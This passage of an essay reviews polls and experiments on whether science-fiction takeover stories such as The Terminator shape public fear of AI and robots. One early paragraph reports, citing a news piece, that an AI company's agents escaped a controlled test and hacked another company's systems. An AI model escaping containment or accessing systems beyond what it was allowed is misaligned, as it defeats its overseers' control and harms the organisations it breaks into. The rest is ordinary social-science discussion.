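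Differences in worry by age also count against the simple claim that exposure to dystopian stories makes people worry. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, think today's young adults have probably met more of these stories than older people have. If the stories produced worry, young Americans should have been the most worried all along, but in 2021 they were the least worried. That year, 31 per cent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, against 43 per cent of those aged 65 and over. By 2026 the figure for young adults had risen to 55 per cent, and the share of them who expected AI to cut jobs had gone from 61 to 73 per cent in two years. Younger and older people differ in many other ways, so these figures are evidence against the simple claim but don't refute it.

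Real events, as well as films, now make people afraid of machines. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes how OpenAI revealed in the summer of 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. It also reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In the poll, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 69 per cent had followed the news that the companies themselves were calling for a slowdown. Someone who told a pollster that September that AI might escape human control could have been thinking of either Skynet or recent news.

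The events of the summer don't seem to have changed the broadest measures much. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55 per cent. In September 2026, after the hack, it was 53 per cent. Perhaps people judge AI's effect on their daily lives separately from its effect on human survival. Quinnipiac's September release gives no earlier figure for the survival question, so it is hard to say how much of the 73 per cent was new.

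### What people think of unprompted

Many people will agree that an idea is worrying when a poll presents it to them, so open questions are more useful for learning what they already had in mind. When Brewer and colleagues asked an open question about AI in March 2020, nearly half of the answers were general remarks about science and technology, such as "robots" or "computers". About 13 per cent described AI as something dangerous or out of control, which the researchers call a "Pandora's box" frame, and 9 per cent described it as a means of progress.

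The most common worry in the dangerous group was takeover. Of 1,936 people, 56 (about 3 per cent) mentioned the end of the world or machines taking over, while 39 mentioned surveillance and 38 mentioned job losses. Science fiction came up in 11 per cent of answers, and 35 people named the Terminator films or Skynet. Many answers were only a word or two long, so people may have had fears that they didn't type. Even so, 3 per cent is far below 73 per cent. Part of the gap is due to six years of news between the surveys, and part is due to people having to name a fear themselves in one survey but only agree with a stated one in the other.

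Brewer and colleagues found that people who answered with a film were no more opposed to AI than anyone else, after controlling for other differences between respondents. Those who gave a Pandora's box answer were more opposed. People who watched a lot of science fiction were more likely to name a film but no more likely to describe AI as a danger. So thinking first of *The Terminator* doesn't necessarily show what a person wants done about AI.

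Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in the same spring for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), and they also found that takeover ranked low. When asked which of a set of abilities AI could have, 624 people chose replacing human jobs, 532 chose running surveillance on people, and 228 chose taking over the world. When asked which images from entertainment came to mind, more people chose helpful robots (647) than killer robots (527), which is roughly the balance researchers find when they count the robots in films.

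### Do people who watch more fear more?

The claim that films make people afraid usually rests on cultivation theory, which holds that long exposure to media shifts people's picture of the world towards what the media show. George Gerbner, an American communication researcher, developed the theory to explain the effects of television. If television is full of crime, people who watch it for many hours a day should come to think the streets are more dangerous than they are. The effect is supposed to build up over years, so no single programme has to persuade them of anything.

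We can use cultivation theory to predict fear of robots only if we know how films portray them. If nearly all film robots are killers, heavy viewers should be more afraid than light viewers. If friendly and hostile robots are about equally common, as the counts suggest, there may be no overall effect, or the effect may depend on whether a viewer prefers films like *Star Wars* or films like *The Terminator*. For this reason, some researchers prefer to study the effects of a single genre, though science fiction includes both kinds of film.

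Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, drew partly on cultivation theory. They surveyed 379 Americans with an average age of 66, a group they hoped might one day accept robots as carers. Each person listed up to three films with a robot in them and then answered questions about the robots. The more film robots people recalled, the less anxious they were about robots in general, which is the opposite of what a worried roboticist would expect. According to Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, this held whatever the robots were like, and the researchers counted it among their most surprising results. The films recalled most often included both *The Terminator* and *Wall-E*.

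The measure is weaker than it sounds because all 379 people recalled at least one robot film: 160 recalled one, 129 recalled two and 90 recalled three. The study therefore can't compare them with people who had never seen one. It also counts the films people remembered, which may differ from the number they had seen. A woman who saw *The Terminator* once and has avoided robots ever since would count as having one film, while a *Star Wars* fan who loves robots could easily have three. In the fan's case, the love of robots would have led to the longer list of films.

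Sundar and colleagues also fitted a model that links the number of robots people recalled to their anxiety, and anxiety to how useful and easy to use they thought robots were and whether they intended to adopt one. The results suggest that anxiety about robots makes older people less willing to have one, which supports the acceptance argument. The researchers advised designers to reduce this anxiety by adding features that remind people of robots from films and by making robots look more human and more sympathetic, rather than by giving them a moral code.

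### Why a correlation won't settle it

The main problem with all these surveys is that people choose which films they watch, which can make the results very misleading.

Suppose that 100 people like technology and 100 dislike it. Of those who like it, 20 are afraid of robots and 80 watch robot films. Of those who dislike it, 60 are afraid of robots and 20 watch the films. Suppose also that the films have no effect on anybody, so within each group the same share of viewers and non-viewers are afraid.

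The 100 viewers then include 80 technology lovers, 16 of them afraid, and 20 technology haters, 12 of them afraid, for a total of 28 fearful viewers. The 100 non-viewers include 20 lovers, 4 of them afraid, and 80 haters, 48 of them afraid, for a total of 52. A researcher who compared the two groups would find that film viewers were about half as likely to be afraid, and might conclude that films calm people down, even though the films had no effect.

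If the films instead raised the share of viewers who are afraid by 10 percentage points in each group, 38 of the 100 viewers would be afraid, and still 52 of the non-viewers. The films would have frightened 10 people who would otherwise have been calm, yet in the survey they would still appear to reduce fear.

The bias could also run the other way. Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots* (2017) describes a study in which people who feared robots and unfamiliar technology were also much more likely to fear losing their jobs and to suffer from anxiety. If anxious people enjoy frightening films, surveys will find fear among viewers of takeover stories even if they were already afraid before watching them.

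Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring the factors they think cause both the viewing and the fear, then comparing people who are alike in those factors. This works only for factors they have thought of and measured well, so they need random assignment to deal with those they missed or measured badly.

### Asking the same people twice

Short of an experiment, the best approach is to follow the same people over time. Brewer and colleagues re-interviewed 1,205 of their respondents in September and October 2020, about six months after the first interview, to look for changes in support for AI. They measured each person's support by averaging three answers, on whether to develop AI, fund research on it or ban it, on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). Because the analysis accounts for what each person thought in March, a long-standing love of technology is less likely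 to be mistaken for an effect of films.

Overall, science fiction viewing made no detectable difference. People who watched a lot of it were about as supportive as others at the first interview, and their views had not shifted by the second. The researchers suggest that the effects of menacing and friendly portrayals of machines may have cancelled each other out.

They did find that the link depended on what else people did. In their model, each step up in science fiction viewing (from a few times a month to a few times a week, for instance) goes with a change in later support of about

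0.02 + 0.06*n* − 0.09*t*

where *n* is how often the person follows news about technology and *t* is how often he or she talks about it with family, friends or colleagues. Both start at 0 for the lowest answer, and "a few times a week" counts as 2.

For somebody who follows technology news a few times a week but hardly ever talks about technology, the sum is 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.14, so more science fiction goes with more support for AI. For somebody who talks about technology a few times a week but ignores the news, the sum is 0.02 − 0.18 = −0.16, so more science fiction goes with less support. For somebody who does both, the sum is 0.02 + 0.12 − 0.18 = −0.04, which is close to zero.

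Brewer and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. News coverage of AI at the time was more often hopeful than alarming, so people who followed it may have found the friendly robots more believable and the killers less so. In conversation, though, a killer robot makes a better topic than a helpful one. They had made no prediction about conversation, so at least that part of the explanation came after the result. The effect is also small, since all the interactions together explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in people's answers.

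The study's measures also don't closely match the Frankenstein complex. Respondents said how often they watched "science fiction shows and movies", a category that includes both *Star Trek* and *The Terminator*, and a person may oppose public funding for AI research because of the cost rather than fear of machines. The study is good evidence that science fiction as a whole doesn't turn its viewers against AI, but weaker evidence about takeover stories in particular.

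### People who find the films realistic

Nader and colleagues asked people whether entertainment portrays AI realistically. Fear may depend more on how much of a film viewers believe than on how many films they have seen.

Their results on fear are mixed. People who found the portrayals realistic were more likely than those who found them unrealistic to think that AI could take over the world (24 against 19 per cent), but less likely to think that it could replace human jobs (54 against 69 per cent) or run surveillance on people (45 against 59 per cent). They were also far more open to an affectionate relationship with an AI, and more optimistic about AI's future.

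The takeover result is the one people would most like to quote, but it is the least reliable. The paper reports it as statistically significant, but a standard chi-square test on the four counts it prints (108 and 347 among the believers, 33 and 142 among the rest) gives about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 3.8. The published test may have included people who had no view on realism. Even so, a difference of 5 points between groups of this size could easily be due to chance. The differences over jobs and surveillance are much larger and don't have this problem.

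People who said they learned about AI from entertainment were about as likely to hold the takeover belief as those who didn't. Only 35 per cent of respondents rated the portrayal of AI in the Terminator films as realistic, and 29 per cent said the same of *The Matrix*. The highest score was 57 per cent, for *Black Mirror*, a television series that is often about what people do to each other with new gadgets.

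People who trust the films seem to overlook ordinary harms involving jobs and surveillance. This might offer some support for the distortion claim, but that claim is about distortion by fear, and these people were the optimists. If films led them to neglect surveillance, they did so by making AI seem lovable.

The results therefore differ in direction as well as size. Sundar and colleagues' result is in the same direction as that of Riek and colleagues' survey, and Brewer and colleagues found no overall link. But Young and Carpenter, whose work was mainly an experiment, found that science fiction viewers had more reservations about robotics. The studies used different measures on different people, so all of them could be right. None is good evidence that films have made the public afraid.

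### Japan and the West

Comparing countries might seem to avoid the problem of people choosing their own fiction, since nobody chooses the country whose stories they grow up with. Frédéric Kaplan, a French researcher, argued that people in Japan fear robots less than people in the West do. Fiction might help explain the difference, since many of Japan's best-loved robots are heroes, unlike Skynet. One is Astro Boy, a robot child who first appeared in comics in the early 1950s.

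Researchers have used the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire in Japan and Britain to measure people's hopes and anxieties about humanoid robots. An anxious answer might come from fear of a robot revolt or from worry about who will pay for the robot, so it is not necessarily evidence of the Frankenstein complex, despite the questionnaire's name.

Even a clear gap between the two countries would not show that Astro Boy had caused it. Japan and Britain also differ in religion, in the age of their populations and in how many people have worked beside an industrial robot, and comparing only two countries cannot show which difference matters. People in different places may also use a scale of agreement differently. A cautious respondent who keeps to the middle will seem less afraid than a blunt one with the same feelings. The two audiences are also not isolated from each other. Vicsek and Pinter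 note that studies across countries have found the influence of Western science fiction all over the world, although some Asian countries remain more distinct.

A better test of Kaplan's claim would compare people within Japan who grew up with different stories. It would have the same problem as the American surveys, because the participants would also have chosen what to read.

### Sixty students in Budapest

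Surveys can show how many people fear machines but are poor at showing how people draw on films they have seen. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students, aged 19 to 23, at universities in Budapest about the future of AI and robots. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. None was studying science or engineering, and only 15 liked science fiction.

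The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very bad future and a very good one, regardless of how likely each was, and separately asked what they expected to happen. Surveys tend to combine these two questions.

The students easily imagined bad futures, and for many the first image came from *The Terminator*. One described everything in flames and people fighting a civil war against robots, then added that this was probably from a film whose title he had forgotten. About a third of the students used a title as shorthand and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest. When asked for a bad future, one simply answered, "Like the Matrix!"

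The students described good futures in little detail. They said that healthcare and education would be better, or that robots would do the washing-up. Several imagined machines like the robot vacuum cleaner doing other housework. More than half said that the bad future was easier to talk about. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap". They attribute it to a shortage of stories about good futures, since films had shown the students detailed catastrophes but almost nothing positive.

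But hardly any of the students took the films as forecasts. Six thought science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two thought it highly realistic. The rest were in between, typically saying that it exaggerates a real problem and that the worst outcomes are a century or two away. A few had come to like AI more because they thought the films portrayed it unfairly.

Films also reached people who had never watched them. One student said that *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he hadn't seen it, and another knew about machine takeovers from jokes on the internet. This is a problem for surveys that measure exposure by viewing. If people who don't watch science fiction still pick up takeover stories elsewhere, comparing them with viewers will understate whatever effect the stories have.

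Asking people whether films influence them doesn't work very well either. Eight of the 60 interviewees said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight brought up science fiction unprompted during the interview.

The differences between the two rounds of interviews match the polls. In 2021 and 2022, the most capable AI most students had encountered was Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, and they often relied mainly on science fiction for their ideas about AI. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought the chatbot made science fiction films seem less far-fetched, while others thought it showed that the films were exaggerated.

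Vicsek and Pinter see a political danger if the most vivid risks are distant ones, such as a robot war in 200 years, because people may then feel little urgency about the biased software in use today. They also raise the possibility that people will dismiss a serious risk because it sounds like a film. Both are versions of the distortion claim, but they would affect policy in different ways. The interviews give some support to the first, particularly those held before ChatGPT, when students had little to say about present harms. But the second round suggests that the distortion fades when people get some experience of real AI.

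The participants were sixty students at universities in one capital city, so the findings may not hold for the wider public. Vicsek and Pinter point out that young people may feel differently about technology from older people, and they cite work by Liang and Lee (2017) suggesting that fear of AI may be lower among the young and the well educated. The second round also involved different students from the first, so the interviews can't show whether any individual changed their mind.

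The gap itself is better established than the idea that films caused it. Nobody interviewed a comparison group of students who had grown up without films such as *The Terminator*. Disaster might be easier to describe than contentment in any culture, because more happens in it. One student said that a bad future has more drama than one where everybody is satisfied. If so, film-makers and students could both find disaster easier to describe without the films having influenced the students.

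### Guardrails and moral rules

These findings don't show whether frightened people want robots with moral constraints, robots with an off switch, or no robots. The recent polls come closest to an answer with their questions about control. About 8 in 10 Americans told the Associated Press and its polling partner NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, the Los Angeles Times reports. Quinnipiac found that 91 per cent thought it important for the United States to establish "guardrails" for AI systems, and that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

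All three questions are about what governments should do to AI or the companies that make it, so these very large majorities don't show support for the Three Laws. A guardrail could be a moral rule inside the machine, but it could also be a licence, an inspection or a speed limit, and the respondents didn't have to choose. A person could answer yes to all three questions and still reject the idea of giving a robot a conscience.

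Human control and moral constraints can conflict. A household robot that refuses its owner's order to push a visitor down the stairs puts its own judgement above the owner's. Most people would be glad of that refusal, but they might be less glad if the robot refused to fetch a third glass of wine. A poll about "human control" alone can't show whether the public would, like Asimov, put the ban on harm above obedience.

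The acceptance argument also depends on people changing their minds about robots once the constraints are in place. In Nader and colleagues' survey, 51 per cent would not have been comfortable with an AI as a carer for themselves or a loved one, and 26 per cent would. But a daughter might object to a machine looking after her father because she thinks he ought to have human company, not because she fears it will hurt him.

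Moral constraints would reassure people only if they believed the constraints were real. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A manufacturer's assurance that its robot puts people first would probably not convince many of them, but an independent inspector's might.

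## What experiments find about the effect of stories

The main problem with surveys of film viewers is that viewers choose their own films. Experiments avoid this by randomly assigning what each participant sees, so people who love technology and people who hate it should be spread about evenly between the groups. Any later difference between the groups then comes from either what the researchers showed them or chance, and statistics can estimate how large a difference chance alone is likely to produce.

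Few experiments use stories about robots, and the robots in those stories tend to be friendly. Much of the evidence comes from researchers who reminded people of films or gave them alarming articles to read, instead of showing them a story.

### A label and a reminder

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published an experiment on "killer robots" in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarised it on the politics website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons killer robots, and critics accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public. If the critics are right, both the name and the thought of science fiction films should make people more hostile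 to the weapons.

Young and Carpenter varied both the wording and the order of their questions. Some respondents read about "autonomous weapons" and others about "killer robots". Half of the sample gave their views on the weapons after saying which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several featuring killer robots. The other half answered the film questions afterwards.

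Asking about films first is a form of priming, which means bringing a subject to mind before a question to see whether the answers change. Most people don't have a finished opinion about autonomous weapons. When a pollster asks for one, they form it from whatever comes to mind, and someone who has just ticked a film about a robot assassin will be thinking of that film. If the reminder makes people more hostile to the weapons, they must already connect the films with them, and that connection must affect their answers. But priming only brings out what is already in memory, so it can't show that the films created the fear.

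Neither the label nor the reminder measurably changed responses across the sample as a whole. With 500 people in each half, chance alone can produce a gap of about 6 percentage points, so the reminder may have had a small effect that the survey missed, but a large effect is unlikely.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, and more opposed still if the film questions came first. Young and Carpenter call this a strong effect of killer robot fiction among fans, but only part of it is an effect in the experimental sense. The label and the order of the questions were randomized, but people had chosen for themselves, over many years, how many films to watch. The gap between fans and everybody else is therefore a correlation, with the same problem as correlations in surveys. People who distrust the military, for example, may enjoy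 films in which a military computer goes wrong.

Comparing fans who got the film questions first with fans who got them last is fairer, because chance alone decided the order. This comparison supports the narrower conclusion that reminding fans of these films makes them more hostile to autonomous weapons, at least for the length of the survey.

An effect on fans can easily disappear in the whole sample. If fans were a tenth of the sample (an invented figure), and the reminder raised opposition among them by 20 points but had no effect on anyone else, opposition in the whole sample would rise by only 2 points. Results for fans alone also call for caution, because a tenth of 1,000 people is 100, or 50 in each half, and chance can produce a gap of nearly 20 points between groups that small.

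The reminder may have had no effect on most people because the films never made them fear such weapons, or because the films had influenced them so strongly that they already thought of *The Terminator* when they read about a weapon that picks its own targets. Young and Carpenter have some evidence for the first explanation. When they let people explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical objections. They conclude that Americans oppose the weapons mainly because of the weapons themselves rather than science fiction. This is probably right, although people are poor judges of what has influenced them, as the Budapest interviews showed.

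An autonomous weapon is also an odd test case for the Frankenstein complex. It kills people when it works as intended, so people can oppose it without believing in a robot revolt. The First Law would not make such a weapon acceptable, since forbidding it to injure people would make it useless as a weapon.

### What changes people's minds about killer robots

Claims about what autonomous weapons would do seem to matter more than what people call them. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, started from an earlier survey by Carpenter that had found widespread opposition to the weapons. In his experiment, reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), some respondents gave their opinion without context. Others first read that the weapons would protect American troops, that they were more effective than the alternatives, or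 that they were not more effective.

Given no context, 48 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 38 per cent supported them, which agrees with Carpenter's finding. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to say that the weapons offend the public conscience.

The phrase "public conscience" has a legal meaning. The Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899, appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where the law of war is otherwise silent, and opponents of autonomous weapons had cited it. Carpenter replied that Horowitz's method could not measure public conscience. She argued that if researchers tell people to assume a weapon works and will save their own soldiers, some will naturally support it, just as some people accept torture when a question assumes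 it will stop a bomb. She also objected that he had tested arguments for the weapons but none against them, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions. She preferred to ask a plain question and let people explain their answers.

Horowitz replied that he had not tried to measure the public conscience. He had left out the arguments against the weapons because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them, and he wanted to test how firm that opposition was. He said it would have been remarkable if even the most favourable arguments had changed nobody's mind. He added that plain questions have faults too, because someone who dislikes all weapons will object to autonomous ones whether or not the autonomy bothers them, and many people have no settled opinion to explain. Carpenter disagreed, writing in a comment beneath his article that he had asked people to turn their consciences off for long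 enough to answer his questions.

Carpenter and Horowitz hardly disagree about the data. Carpenter's open questions are better for learning what people fear before anybody has argued with them, and Horowitz's experiment is better for predicting what they will accept afterward. The argument that robots need moral constraints to win public acceptance is about what people will accept, so Horowitz's result is a problem for it. Respondents became more willing to accept a machine built to kill people after hearing that it was useful, though nobody had promised them that it had morals. In a later talk, reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms also went away when they heard that America's adversaries were already developing such weapons.

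This doesn't show that moral constraints would fail to reassure people. Horowitz did not ask respondents about a weapon with a moral code, so he could not compare the two kinds of reassurance. His respondents were also a convenience sample, not a representative one, and people may think differently about a robot in their own home. But people can evidently overcome a good deal of unease about a machine when they see what they would gain from it.

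### Robot and Frank

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested the effect of watching a whole film about a friendly robot. They recruited 65 students in Germany and kept the results of 56, leaving out those who missed the second part of the study or already knew one of the films. Of these students, 29 had been randomly assigned to watch *Robot and Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who interview a man who claims to have invented a time machine.

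The control film was a good choice. It is also near-future science fiction, came out the same summer, and is about as long, and the students found it just as absorbing. The main relevant difference is that it has nothing to do with robots.

Right after the film, the students answered three sets of questions on a scale from 1 to 5. One set measured how clear an idea they had of what a humanlike service robot could do for old people. Another measured how well such robots fitted their principles and self-image, a fit the researchers call the link to the self. The third measured their willingness to use one, for themselves in old age or for a relative in need of care. They answered the same questions online about two weeks later.

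*Robot and Frank* made the students' idea of service robots clearer by a full point on the five-point scale, and the difference was still 0.97 points after two weeks. The film had no detectable effect on their willingness to use a service robot. Students who had seen it scored 0.16 points higher on willingness, with a standard error of 0.25, so the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two thirds. After two weeks the difference in willingness was 0.12 points.

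The researchers nevertheless conclude that science fiction leads to greater acceptance of robots. They base this on an indirect effect with three steps. The film gave people a clearer idea of robots, people with a clearer idea felt a closer link to them, and people who felt a closer link were more willing to use them. The indirect effect, calculated by multiplying the sizes of the three steps, was statistically significant both times.

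The chain is only one of four routes from the film to willingness in their model. The published coefficients allow us to work out all four for the answers that the students gave straight after the film:

| Route from the film to willingness | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Through a clearer idea and then a closer link | 1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 | +0.30 |
| Through the link alone | −0.30 × 0.79 | −0.24 |
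| Through a clearer idea alone | 1.00 × 0.07 | +0.07 |
| Direct | 0.03 | +0.03 |
| Total | | +0.16 |

The −0.30 in the second row means that, among students with an equally clear idea of service robots, those who had watched *Robot and Frank* felt somewhat less of a link to them. This estimate is very uncertain, and the true difference may be zero. Taken at face value, though, it is almost as large as the positive effect the film had by giving students a clearer idea of the robots. Appel and colleagues allow for something like this, suggesting that understanding a new technology better can also make people dislike it.

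Another weakness of the indirect effect is that the experiment randomized only which film each student saw. It didn't randomize who felt a link to robots, so the later steps in the chain are ordinary correlations. The correlation between feeling that link and being willing to use a robot is 0.82, which is extremely high. The first was measured by asking students whether using robots to support old people was in line with their principles, and the second by asking whether they could imagine using one. Someone who simply likes the idea of care robots would say yes to both, so the two sets of questions may measure the same attitude.

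The experiment is good evidence that one film can teach people what a robot might do, and that they remember it for at least two weeks. It is weak evidence that a friendly film makes anybody want a robot. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect on willingness in either direction. It provides no evidence about hostile films, though Appel and colleagues say that stories in which a new technology is the dangerous result of human hubris might have a more negative effect.

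Two of the same researchers, Martina Mara and Markus Appel, ran an earlier experiment on the uncanny valley (Mara and Appel, 2015). As Appel and colleagues summarise it, some people read a short story about an android and others read a leaflet with information about it. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie, and the difference depended on how human it seemed to them. Eeriness, like the fear of revolt, could keep people from wanting a robot in the house. If this result holds, a roboticist could make a robot more welcome by giving it a story, without changing how it makes decisions.

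### Alarming articles

Recent experiments come closer to the hostile machines of the acceptance argument, but they use articles instead of films. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans online between January and May 2026. They mainly wanted to find out whether it matters if a text describes AI as though it were a person, for example by writing that a model "thinks". They also wanted to check that reading a text could change anyone's views within a single session, so they gave one group the "Doomsday packet", which contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. This group had 97 people after the researchers excluded those who did badly on a reading test.

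Readers of the Doomsday packet came to see AI's effect on society as worse than they had thought, and they became less confident that testing can make AI systems safe. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the answers would be if the packet had an effect than if it had none. It was about 147,000 for the effect on society and about 37 for safety testing. Both are strong evidence of an effect, but they don't necessarily mean that people changed their minds by much. There was moderate evidence that the packet did not change what people expected AI to do to human work. The result was inconclusive for the question closest to the takeover stories, which was whether people might lose control of AI.

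These figures compare the same readers' answers before and after the Doomsday packet, without a comparison group that read something else. Some of the change could therefore come from answering questions about AI twice, or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The result for safety testing is less secure than the one for society. The question about society was the same both times, but the questions about safety testing changed, and the later ones may have invited more doubtful answers.

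In the main experiment, with 718 people, describing AI as if it were a person made almost no difference to their views. Wording also hardly mattered in the experiment that tested the label "killer robots". In the experiments by Hou and colleagues and by Horowitz, however, people did respond to claims about what the machines would do.

If the result for safety testing holds up, it also suggests a difficulty for the acceptance argument. A manufacturer would have to convince people that its constraints work, presumably by testing them. But people who had read about the dangers of AI had less faith in tests, so the fear that makes people want reassurance may also make them harder to convince.

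It isn't clear how far results from articles carry over to films, because viewers of *The Terminator* know that the story is made up, while an article's readers know that its author means it. Appel and colleagues describe research by Rapp and colleagues in which people used information from fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from stories with an ordinary setting. If the same is true of stories about robots, a film should persuade people less than an article that makes the same claim, although holding their attention for two hours may make the film more persuasive.

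*The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes two online experiments in which people read a short invented account of how an assistant, either an AI or a human, behaved at work. The researchers then measured attitudes to AIs or people in general. According to the paper's subtitle, "Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One". If people generalise like that from a few sentences about an office assistant, they might also generalise from Skynet, although they have much less reason to think that Skynet resembles anything they will meet.

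The other set of experiments is about fiction but not about machines. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris found in three experiments that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical action. This shows that fiction can change political attitudes, at least for a while. It also suggests that researchers who only ask people how afraid they are may miss part of the effect, because a film like *The Matrix* might make viewers more willing to approve of destroying computers without making them more afraid of computers.

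### Extinction headlines and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distortion claim experimentally in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They examined what they call the distraction hypothesis, that talk of AI destroying humanity takes people's attention away from the harm it does now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

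Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read nothing or to read five headlines with short opening texts about either AI's existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival), its immediate harms, or its benefits. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were in the next ten years, and how serious they would be, though not every experiment included every rating.

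The headlines about existential risk did make people more worried about catastrophe. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis were true, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. This is what happened to those ratings, compared with the people who read nothing:

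| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
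| Impact if they occur | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *p* value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their *p* values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 effects were zero, three or four of the unadjusted values would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance.

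Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that clearly passes the threshold. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about immediate harms too. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which only just misses the threshold. A believer in distraction would quote this result, and the third experiment was partly an attempt to repeat it, but the change there was a rise of 0.11. Judging from the published *p* value, the true effect in the third experiment was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely. Chance doesn't easily explain the gap between the two results. It might matter that people in the second experiment rated one randomly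 chosen harm of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them, or that half of the people in the second were British. The third experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and designed to check the earlier ones.

The study is therefore good evidence against one version of the distortion claim, that hearing about a robot apocalypse makes a person stop caring about biased software. It is weaker evidence against the versions that concern policy, because participants could rate both dangers 8 out of 10, while a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon or a foundation with one grant to give has to choose between them. Hoes was careful on this point in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

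The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on political agendas, funding and regulation unsettled. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. No experiment on the public can test that argument, because it is about institutions.

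However, critics of science fiction have often made the claim about individuals. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that popular culture distracted the public from what AI can currently do. One said that vivid thought experiments make very advanced AI easy to talk about, but that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there. The experts may be right about where the greatest risk lies, but to show that the public is distracted, they would need evidence that people who take in these stories care less about other risks. Hoes and Gilardi looked for that effect and did not find it consistently.

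They looked for it with headlines, though, and the distortion claim is about fear drawn from fiction. A film might distract people where a headline doesn't, by giving them such a definite picture of a dangerous machine that biased software no longer seems to belong in the same category. Some of the students in Budapest talked about AI rather like that before they had used ChatGPT. An experiment could test the idea fairly cheaply by showing people *The Terminator* or a control film, then asking them to divide a fixed budget, so that they had to choose between spending on preventing a takeover and spending on preventing biased decisions.

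### A lifetime of films

All these experiments add a small amount of alarming material, or a friendly robot, to whatever people have already absorbed. Cultivation theory is about the effects of exposure over the decades before the experiment, and researchers cannot randomly assign children to grow up without films like *The Terminator*.

One more story can have almost no effect on people even if the stories they have already seen had a very large one. For example, if a person's fear could rise by at most 40 points, and each takeover story added half of the rise that remained, the first story would add 20 points, the second 10 and the third 5. After ten stories the person would be within 0.04 points of the maximum, and an eleventh would add about 0.02. A researcher who showed that eleventh story to a group of such people would detect no effect and might conclude that takeover stories are harmless,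 although the earlier ones had raised everyone's fear by almost 40 points.

Experiments can also overstate a story's lasting effect by measuring fear that fades by the next day. Appel and colleagues guarded against this by questioning participants again after two weeks, but Young and Carpenter, Hou and colleagues, and Hoes and Gilardi report only answers given during the session.

Researchers could better estimate the effect of long exposure by studying people who have seen few takeover stories, such as young children, or by showing people a whole series over several months. Both would be expensive, and the children's parents might object.

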